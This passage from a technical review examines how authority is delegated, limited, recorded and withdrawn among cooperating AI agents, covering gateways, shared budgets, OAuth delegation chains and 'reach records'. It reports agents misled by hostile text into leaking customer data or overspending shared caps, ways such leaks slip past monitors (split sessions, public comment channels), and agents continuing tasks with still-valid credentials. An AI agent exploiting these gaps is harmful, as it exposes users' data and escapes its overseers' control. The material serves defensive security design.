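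*Agent-ZTA* separates the authority an agent received from the authority it may currently use. If an agent higher up the chain appears compromised, policy might let the agents below it continue reading but stop them from writing. An incident lower down can restrict the affected branch without restricting the parent's other work. The paper works through examples but reports no experiment.

### Permissions that an agent already holds

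The attenuation rule limits only the permissions Planner passes on. It doesn't restrict what Mail does with its own login, so Planner can pass on no permissions and still have Mail send customer data outside the company.

The remedy is to move Mail's login to a gateway, which would use it only for requests that carry a suitable grant. Tran-Truong and colleagues add that the network must stop agents from connecting directly to outside services, since a monitor cannot control an action that bypasses it.

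The company must then put every important tool behind the gateway, and work stops if the gateway fails. An attacker who takes control of the gateway can ignore all the limits. To test a way of reducing this danger, Patil simulated three copies of the signing service and required at least two to approve each token. The system kept working safely when one copy crashed or produced false signatures, and refused to issue tokens when two crashed.

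This is not always possible, as with the agent that reports average salaries or the travel company's booking agent. In these cases, the company has to restrict the operation the agent offers or the data it sends to the agent.

### What a parent gains from several children

The proof covers each chain separately. In Ana and Ben's joint project, Planner could use Ana's grant to have Records read a customer record, and Ben's grant to have Mail send that record outside the company. Each child stays within its own root's authority, but the data still leaves the company.

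*Agent-ZTA* does not combine permissions from different paths to justify a single request, but Planner can still copy text between two requests that are each allowed. The same problem can arise with a single user if the child agents have permissions of their own.

One remedy is to check each action against what every branch has already done. *Bounded Agents* does this within a session, so a read by one child agent can block a later message from another. Because the check is based on types of action, not content, it may block a harmless message after another agent has read something unrelated. It also allowed a test attack that split the reading and sending between two sessions, because each session has its own history.

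Labels that stay with the data can be more precise. For example, the gateway could block only messages based on customer records. But when a language model summarises or rewords a record, the software must either apply the label to everything the model writes afterwards or risk losing track of the data.

Shared storage needs similar care. Patil tested 50 cases in which two delegation chains ran side by side. In five of them, a change made by one chain undermined an assumption behind the other's work. Rechecking the affected chain after each relevant change made all 50 safe. To do this, the service must track which chains have read which records, and Patil warns that this could slow a busy system.

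### Harm within the root's own authority

If Ana may both read customer records and send outside mail, her agents can leak those records while obeying the rule at every step. The proof guarantees only that her agents stay within her authority, and an outcome that requires combining permissions, such as this leak, can fall within that authority.

*Bounded Agents* addresses this with a list, X, of prohibited combinations. The gateway can let an agent read confidential data or send outside mail, but not both in the same session. Someone has to write the list, which had three to nine pairs for each domain tested. Removing one pair raised the success rate of data theft on InjecAgent from 0% to 39.9%.

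Some employees need a prohibited combination for their work, such as sending customers their own records. The design can lift the ban on a pair before the session starts, based on the user's declared purpose. This allows the work but removes that protection for the whole session.

Unlike a list of combinations, AgentCap can stop a single harmful action, such as paying the wrong person, by checking where the recipient's name came from. This works only if someone has marked the recipient as sensitive and specified which sources to trust. Some of the attacks that still succeeded with GPT-4o used details that nobody had marked.

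A permitted destination can also be public. All of DelegateGuard's leaks in complete workflows came from a code-review task, in which the agent was supposed to post comments that outsiders could read. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no monitor can prevent such leaks if it ignores the content and amount of what an agent sends. Such a monitor can't distinguish a harmless comment from one that contains a secret, so it must allow both or block both. A content check can tell them apart in principle, but the one in their experiment blocked 80% of legitimate tasks.

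### Budgets shared by parallel children

Suppose Planner has €100 left and creates three children. The attenuation rule lets it give each child a limit of €100, because no child has more than its parent, but together the children could spend €300. With n children and a remaining budget B, the total could reach nB. AgentCap's token rule by itself allows this because it compares each child's budget only with its parent's.

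Planner could divide the money in advance, so that

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ B

where bᵢ is the limit for child i. The children can then work without checking with each other, but one may run out while another has money it does not need.

The alternative is for a service outside the agents to keep a single total for all of them. A child reserves money before spending it and returns whatever it does not use. The service must handle one reservation at a time, or two children could both see €100 available and each spend €80. The customer-service agents that broke their shared cap could look up earlier payments, so giving agents that information is not enough unless something also refuses payments that would exceed the cap.

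Handling payments one at a time causes delay, and every payment depends on the service that keeps the total. Zhou and Zhang point out that the guarantee about combinations in *Bounded Agents* also requires decisions to be made one at a time. If one child asks to read a record while another asks to send a message, two simultaneous checks might each find nothing wrong. In 99% of measurements, a check in *Bounded Agents* took no more than about 0.24 milliseconds on an otherwise idle computer, excluding network delays and any wait for other agents' checks.

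### Ceilings set by the owner of the data

Attenuation normally leaves the holder free to decide how much to pass on. The owner of the data may want a say as well. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, propose that owners set a ceiling for any further delegation when they agree to share data with another organisation. If C is the owner's ceiling, the rule becomes

G(child) ⊆ G(parent) ∩ C

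Their example is a certificate of origin, a trade document that contains public facts such as the tariff code, commercial details such as the declared value, and the names of the companies involved. The receiving organisation's main agent may read the public facts and commercial details. Sub-agents may read only the public facts, only for customs clearance, and may not delegate further. A sub-agent can therefore look up the tariff code but not who is receiving the goods.

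Ordinary attenuation would also block this request, because the main agent's grant does not cover the recipient's name either. The declared value is a better example of what the ceiling adds. The main agent may read it, so ordinary attenuation would let a sub-agent read it too, but the owner's ceiling would not.

In a system that Lee and Lee have designed but not tested, a sub-agent identifies itself with a chain of signatures that leads back to its organisation. The service that enforces the contract counts the signatures to find how many times the task has passed to another agent, then looks up what the contract allows. Every action needs an answer from this service, and the owner cannot cut off a single sub-agent without amending the contract.

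The ceiling limits only what a sub-agent can get from the owner's service. The main agent can still read the declared value and paste it into the sub-agent's instructions. Lee and Lee acknowledge this gap and leave it to methods that track information flow.

### Should a system limit further delegation?

Some systems limit the number of steps in a chain or prohibit delegation entirely. Karp argues in *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern* that this often makes systems less secure. Suppose a user is allowed to query and update a database but not to delegate, and wants to run a query through a program they don't fully trust. It would be safest to give the program a token that allows only queries, but the ban on delegation prevents this. The user might instead share their own credential, which also lets the program make updates. Nobody can then tell from the log whether the user or the program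 made a change.

Preventing people from sharing credentials doesn't solve the problem, because they can still make requests on someone else's behalf. A limit on delegation depth can also break a legitimate process. If a contract allows three steps and a supplier adds a security check that needs a fourth, the work stops even though nobody has gained authority. Karp recommends asking people not to delegate, letting them record a reason when they do, and using the log to improve the policy.

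This relies on people wanting to follow the policy unless it stops them from doing their jobs. A model misled by hostile text may ignore the request or invent a reason. Agents can also create other agents very quickly, a problem Karp does not discuss. If a depth limit falls by at least one at each step, as in AgentCap, no chain can continue forever. Shorter chains also contain fewer agents that hostile text could mislead.

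The depth of a delegation chain is a poor measure of danger. A single child agent with access to every customer record can do more harm than a chain of five agents that can read only one record. When Tran-Truong and colleagues allowed more delegation steps than the tasks needed, none of their 45 attacks succeeded as a result. But those attacks all depended on authority that other checks already denied, so the test does not show that long chains are safe in general.

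A limit on depth also does little to control the number of agents. If each agent can create six others, three levels allow 258 agents (6 + 36 + 216). A company worried about runaway creation should limit the total number of agents and their shared budget. It could then let any holder create a narrower token for a program it already uses, without counting this as another step. That would avoid the unsafe choice in Karp's database example.

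Owner-declared ceilings are partly open to the same objection. An owner can reasonably decide which fields a sub-agent may read without knowing how the other organisation works, but will find it harder to judge how many steps that organisation needs. Lee and Lee nevertheless suggest a default of one. If this is too strict, the main agent can fetch the data itself and pass it on, and the owner's service will have no record of the agent that used it.

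## How should reachable authority be recorded and kept up to date?

A company that runs several agents needs two kinds of record. A reach record, which an analyst computes before the agents run, describes what they could bring about. A chain record describes who authorised a single request, which agents it passed through, what limits applied at each step and what the agents did.

If a customer's details turn up outside Ana's company, the reach record lists the routes they could have taken, and the chain records may show which one they took. Before any leak, the chain records might contain only ordinary requests, so nobody could tell from them that Planner can send customer data out.

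### What a reach record contains

This is a short reach record for Ana's company, where each agent uses its own permissions:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date and owner | 1 December 2026; security team |
| Agents and versions | Planner 3.1, Records 1.4, Mail 2.0, with the versions of their models, instructions and tools |
| Permissions | Planner: read Ana's calendar. Records: read customer records. Mail: send mail outside the company |
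| Possible calls | Ana to Planner; Planner to Records and Mail. No agent can create another |
| Whose permissions apply | Each agent's own |
| Combination rules | Whoever can get customer data and send text outside can send customer data outside |
| Forbidden outcomes | Customer data leaving the company |
| Computed reach of Planner | Calendar, customer records, outside mail, customer data leaving the company |
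| Derivation of the leak | Planner gets a record from Records, copies it into a message and has Mail send it |
| Unknowns | Do the agents share any storage? Does the lookup tool in Records contact outside services? |

The closure algorithm produces the computed reach and the derivation. The other fields are its inputs or help a reader judge how far to trust the result. For example, a reader can use the versions to check that the record describes the agents now running.

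The record should state whose permissions apply, because this changes what an agent can reach. With the same agents, permissions and calls, Planner could reach only the calendar under chain overlap. This detail is easy to leave out because a developer may settle it once in the software and never write it down.

The analyst should treat each unknown as a possible route until someone has checked it.

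Sempf (2026), in *Authority Graph Formalisation*, proposes a related record, a graph in which each unit of authority has a scope, rules for passing it on, conditions that end it and a trail back to whoever granted it. The scope has to be precise enough for software to decide whether an action falls within it. Analysis of the graph can then find where two units cover the same decision.

Sempf's graph includes only authority that someone has declared, and being able to do something doesn't give an agent authority to do it. That is a good rule for deciding what agents should do, but a record of reachable authority also has to include what they can do without anyone's declaration. For example, a coding agent with a shell can delete files even if the graph gives it no authority to delete them.

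### Agent cards and inventories

Some companies already publish descriptions of their agents. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which lets agents from different developers find and message one another, uses a file called an Agent Card for these descriptions. According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, a card must include the agent's name, description, version, contact addresses, input and output formats, skills and "capabilities".

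The word "capabilities" is misleading here. In Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, it covers whether the agent can stream responses, send notifications and provide a longer card to callers who log in, and which protocol extensions it supports. A card can also include security schemes, but these describe how a caller logs in to the agent, not which logins the agent holds.

Mail's card might therefore list a skill called "send a message". The standard fields don't cover Mail's permission to write to outside addresses, the rule on whose permissions it uses, the agents it can call, or what it and Records could do together. A card may have a digital signature, which helps a reader confirm who issued it and that nobody has altered it, but the description could still be wrong.

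These omissions are partly deliberate, because the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets agents work together without revealing their plans or how their tools work. Businesses have good reasons to want this, but it means even a complete collection of cards cannot replace a reach record. A company could add some of the missing fields through an extension or the longer card.

An inventory of tools, like the one Takashita took of a coding agent, comes closer because it lists what the agent can affect. But computing a joint outcome also requires the calls between agents and the combination rules.

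### How OAuth records delegation

OAuth is the usual starting point for recording delegation chains. An agent that receives an OAuth token often needs a different token to call the next service. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how the agent can exchange the token it has for the one it needs at an authorization server, the service that issues tokens. RFC 8693 is a standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF).

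The new token can allow either impersonation or delegation. An impersonation token identifies only Ana, so the service cannot distinguish the agent from her. A delegation token identifies both Ana and the agent acting for her. To get one, the agent must supply evidence of its own identity as well as Ana's token.

A delegation token names the user in a field called "sub", for subject, and the acting agent in a field called "act". If the request has already passed through other agents, the server can nest their names inside. When Records reads a customer record for Ana at Planner's request, its token might contain:

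```
{
  "sub": "Ana",
  "act": {
    "sub": "Records",
    "act": { "sub": "Planner" }
  }
}
```

The outermost "act" names the agent now acting, and the innermost names the earliest. The standard forbids a service to use the earlier names when deciding whether to allow access. A database that receives this token therefore cannot enforce chain overlap by looking up Planner's permissions. The authorization server would have to enforce it by narrowing the new token's permissions before issuing it.

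The nested fields also contain only identities. They show that the request went through Planner, but not what Planner was entitled to do or what limits it set for Records.

### Signed delegation chains

*Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording each delegation as an entry in a list. Each entry names the delegating agent and the agent that received the task, gives the time, and carries the authorization server's signature. It can also include the permissions passed on, a more detailed policy, a reference to the user's original consent, and the delegating agent's signature. With both signatures, a compromised server cannot invent a delegation, and the delegating agent cannot later deny having made one.

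The proposal also lets the server ask the user before issuing a token. The proposal recommends this when an agent delegates to an unfamiliar agent, when the action is risky, or when the task passes to another organisation.

The limits at each step are optional, which weakens the proposal considerably. In its minimal form, an entry leaves out the permissions, so the service at the end of the chain receives only the final token's permissions. The service cannot check that each agent narrowed the permissions it received, and relies on the server to have checked.

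The draft's example shows how easily this check can fail. Agent A lets agent B perform only the action "cart_op", but B then lets agent C perform "inventory_check", which A's policy does not allow. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that comparing two policies written in an expressive policy language can be impractical, and they let the service rely on the server's signature instead.

The draft also has a mistake in its rule for checking that the chain is unbroken. The draft lists the newest delegation first, so the entry for B to C comes before the entry for A to B. The rule requires the sender in the older entry, A, to match the receiver in the newer one, C, so a service that followed it would reject the example. The rule should compare the older entry's receiver with the newer entry's sender, which are both B.

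A later version of the draft could fix these problems. Liu and colleagues submitted it as individuals, and as of July 2026 no IETF working group had adopted it. Its first version expires on 8 December 2026. The draft builds on a specification for carrying identity between organisations, which is much further along. The IETF (2026) invited final comments on that specification until 11 May.

Nagabhushanaradhya (2025), in *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0*, proposes a similar list in an extension to OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth. Each step in the list must include the permissions granted, so a service can compare them from one step to the next. The token also identifies the agent's type, model, provider and running instance, and may include attestation, which is cryptographic evidence of which software is running. Attestation can help show that Mail's software is genuine,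 but it can't show how Mail's language model will respond to a request.

OIDC-A makes both the list and the signatures on its individual steps optional. It is one author's proposal, despite the "1.0" and the word "standard" in its subtitle, and there is no sign that the OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, has adopted it. Both proposals call their list "delegation_chain", but OIDC-A puts the oldest step first and uses different field names, so a service built for one would misread the other.

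### What a valid chain proves

Suppose every signature in a chain is genuine and every rule has been followed correctly. The service that checks it can answer some questions about the request but not others:

| Question | Can the chain answer it? |
|---|---|
| Who gave the original authority? | Yes, if the service trusts the issuer |
| Which agents passed it on? | Only those that the chain discloses |
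| Did any agent pass on more than it had? | Only if every step includes its limits |
| Did the user intend this action? | No |
| What did the agent do? | No, this needs a log of the action |
| What could the agents do together? | No |

In another example from Liu and colleagues, a user approves the message "Allow shopping assistant to manage cart", and the system interprets this as covering inventory operations too. The token includes a note about the interpretation, which helps an auditor, but the signatures would be just as valid if the user had never meant to allow inventory operations.

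A chain also cannot prove that the agent used the authority described in it. Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, points out that an agent may have another way to reach the same resource, such as the user's own login. Mail's login for the mail server is another example.

An attacker can also exploit the gap between a grant and an action. In *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, Bucci, Caballero and Karp describe a system that signed the permissions and the request separately. An attacker attached a different request to valid permissions, and the developers fixed this by signing both together. A chain record should likewise tie each action, including its target and details, to the grant that allowed it. It should also include refused requests and the version of the reach record in force, so that an investigator can compare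 what happened with what the company thought possible.

Even a perfect record of this kind omits the combined reach. Suppose Ana may read customer records and send outside mail. One valid chain runs from Ana through Planner to Records, and another runs from Ana through Planner to Mail. If Planner copies text from one task into the other, neither chain shows it. Liu and colleagues cover only linear chains and leave branches that rejoin to future work.

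An identifier shared by every token in a workflow would at least help an auditor find both chains. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), a competing draft, includes one but does not define how to merge branches either. To prove the leak, the auditor would still need the message contents or a record of where the text came from.

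### Delegation stored as facts

*Overlaying Governance* describes an approach in which a company stores delegations in a central database instead of relying on the contents of tokens. Each delegation is a fact, such as "Ana delegates to Planner until 17:00". Other facts record which users may see a resource, which agents are active and which part of the organisation they are working in.

When Records asks to read a customer's details, the system looks for three things:

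- a person who may read them
- an unbroken chain of current delegations from that person to Records
- an active session that places Records in the right part of the organisation

*Overlaying Governance* proves that no agent gets access unless all three exist. The system adds these rules to a company's existing permissions without changing what people themselves may do.

The proof can rely on the permission of someone who did not make the request. Suppose Ana and Ben both delegate to the same Planner, and only Ana may read customer records. When Planner works for Ben, the check can succeed because of Ana's delegation. The company could prevent this by giving each user's Planner a separate identity. The published rules also seem to use the same delegation for reading and editing, so an administrator who wants Records to read but not edit would need to add a condition.

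Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. In simulated document and messaging systems with up to about 786,000 stored facts, the median check took less than 7 milliseconds. The average check took up to 2.2 times as long as without delegation, because a few checks were much slower. The comparison may overstate how much the rules themselves slow checks, since the system with delegation was also updating its facts during the test.

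This database is a good source for a reach record. An administrator can query it to find which agents currently have access to a particular file, information that no single token contains. The analyst would still have to add rules for outcomes that require a combination of access, such as a leak that needs both Records and Mail. The company also needs a dated history of changes, because current facts alone cannot show who had access last month.

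### When to compute the reach again

A reach record can become wrong when anything it depends on changes:

| Change | Example in Ana's company |
|---|---|
| Permissions | Mail gains access to shared files |
| Calls or new agents | Planner can now call Newsletter |
| Tools or software | An updated lookup tool contacts an outside service |
| Whose permissions apply | Mail stops using its own permissions and uses Ana's |
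| Location of data | Someone moves payroll files into a folder that Records can read |
| Controls | An administrator removes a filter on outgoing mail |
| Policy | The company forbids sending calendar entries outside |

Replacing the language model does not necessarily change the result of the analysis. If the analyst already assumes that the model might pass on anything it can to anyone it can reach, a new model adds no routes of that kind. But a more capable model may combine separate records to draw conclusions the old one missed, so the analyst should review the rules about inference.

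The best time to recompute reachable authority is before a change takes effect. That way, when approved grants have accumulated over several months, the person reviewing the last one can see that it would complete a route for customer data. Collecting accurate facts takes longer than the calculation, so the company should generate as many of those facts as it can from the settings its systems actually use.

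Chain records can reveal that a reach record is out of date or incomplete, for example when a log shows Planner calling an agent that the reach record omits.

### Withdrawing authority during a task

Authority can also change while agents are working. Under the OAuth standard, exchanging one token for another does not link the two. Jones and colleagues leave it to each system whether cancelling the original token also cancels the new one. Ana's company might therefore cancel Planner's token while Records keeps using a token derived from it.

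Liu and colleagues set a stricter rule. If the user withdraws the original authority, every token derived from it becomes invalid. If Planner withdraws its delegation to Records, every token further down that branch becomes invalid. If the company cancels only the token that Records holds, no other token is affected.

The service that receives a token also has to find out when the token is no longer valid. It can ask the issuer each time, subscribe to notices of cancelled tokens, or accept only tokens with short lifetimes. Liu and colleagues recommend 5 to 15 minutes, although the token in their longest example lasts 45. If Records gets a 15-minute token at 11:55 and the company withdraws Ana's access at noon, a database that checks only the expiry time would let Records keep reading until 12:10.

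Asking the issuer reduces this delay but makes every action depend on the issuer being available. Bucci and colleagues recommend refusing an action when nobody can confirm the authority for it, unless the designer has a specific reason to allow it, as in some emergencies. It would make sense for Ana's company to check with the issuer before sending customer data but accept a short-lived token for reading a calendar.

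With the central database in *Overlaying Governance*, deleting a delegation takes effect at the next check. The agent may still have access through another person's delegation, so the administrator should confirm that no route remains. Neither method recalls a message that Mail has already sent.

Agents can also carry on with a task after its goal has been met or abandoned, using credentials that still work. Bucci and colleagues call this "ghost execution". They also want systems to check whether the person who delegated a task can still change or stop it. If Ana becomes seriously ill, for example, she may be unable to cancel a task that no longer makes sense. An expiry date and a named deputy would deal with many of these cases.

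### When no organisation sees the whole chain

Suppose Planner asks a travel company's agent to book a hotel, and that agent calls the hotel's agent. Ana's company sees only the first request, the hotel sees only the second, and the travel company sees both. Reece's draft calls for each organisation to keep a tamper-evident record that others can join to their own. The draft sets out requirements for such chains but doesn't propose a solution, and it expires on 4 March 2027.

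The hotel could contact Ana's company every time it checks a grant. This would slow each booking, stop it if the company's server were down, and show the company where its agents were active. Reece would rather let the hotel check a signed grant against information it already holds, but the hotel might then miss a recent cancellation. As a compromise, Reece would set a maximum age for the hotel's list of cancelled grants and have the hotel refuse requests when the list is older.

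Two problems remain. First, someone has to establish, at least once, that a signing key belongs to Ana's company. Second, the same permission can mean different things in different places. "Manage booking" might let an agent change a date at one company and charge a card at another, so a chain can pass every signature check even though the permission's meaning changes along the way.

The organisations could exchange summaries to build a reach record in advance, which joining chain records after an incident would not provide. For example, the travel company might state that its agent can pass a traveller's name and dates to hotels and a payment service, without describing its internal agents. Ana's analyst would add this as a rule. If the company gives no summary, the analyst should assume that its agent may pass anything it receives to anyone.

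The analyst can still miss a combination of data when reading summaries. Planner might send Ana's travel dates to the travel company and a customer's name to an events company. If both companies use the same payment service, that service could work out whom Ana is visiting. The analyst would notice this only if both summaries named the service.

### Confidentiality and upkeep

Fuller records are more useful to auditors, but they reveal more about the people and businesses involved. A complete delegation chain may show which suppliers a company uses and how it divides its work. Prasad and colleagues therefore let a system disclose the whole chain, selected parts of it, or only the agent currently acting. They suggest full disclosure for an emergency change to critical infrastructure, partial disclosure for a review of a company merger, and only the current agent for a bank's payment process.

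If earlier agents are hidden from a service, it cannot refuse requests that passed through a particular one. In the stronger versions of the design, each agent signs its own step, and the token contains a cryptographic summary of all the steps so far. Auditors can later use this summary to check evidence that the service never received, provided that the organisations have kept that evidence. Prasad and colleagues' current draft expires on 17 December 2026.

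Token size also limits how much detail can be recorded. Liu and colleagues estimate that each delegation adds 500 to 1,000 bytes, so a chain of five, their suggested maximum, can add as much as 5 KB. Many web servers accept only about 8 KB of header data, including the token. The issuer can instead store the chain and put a reference to it in the token, but then the service depends on the issuer again.

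A reach record is even more sensitive, because its derivations show how to cause the outcomes the company wants to prevent. The security team and auditors need all of it. An administrator approving a new permission may need only the outcomes it would add, and a business partner may need only a summary of what can cross the boundary between the partner and the company.

Keeping every detail current may also not be worth the effort. Ana's company could record each customer database and outside connection separately, but group all the meeting rooms that Planner can book into one entry. It should give the reach record an expiry date as well as an owner. An administrator who relies on an old record may approve a permission that looks harmless only because the record omits an agent someone added last week.
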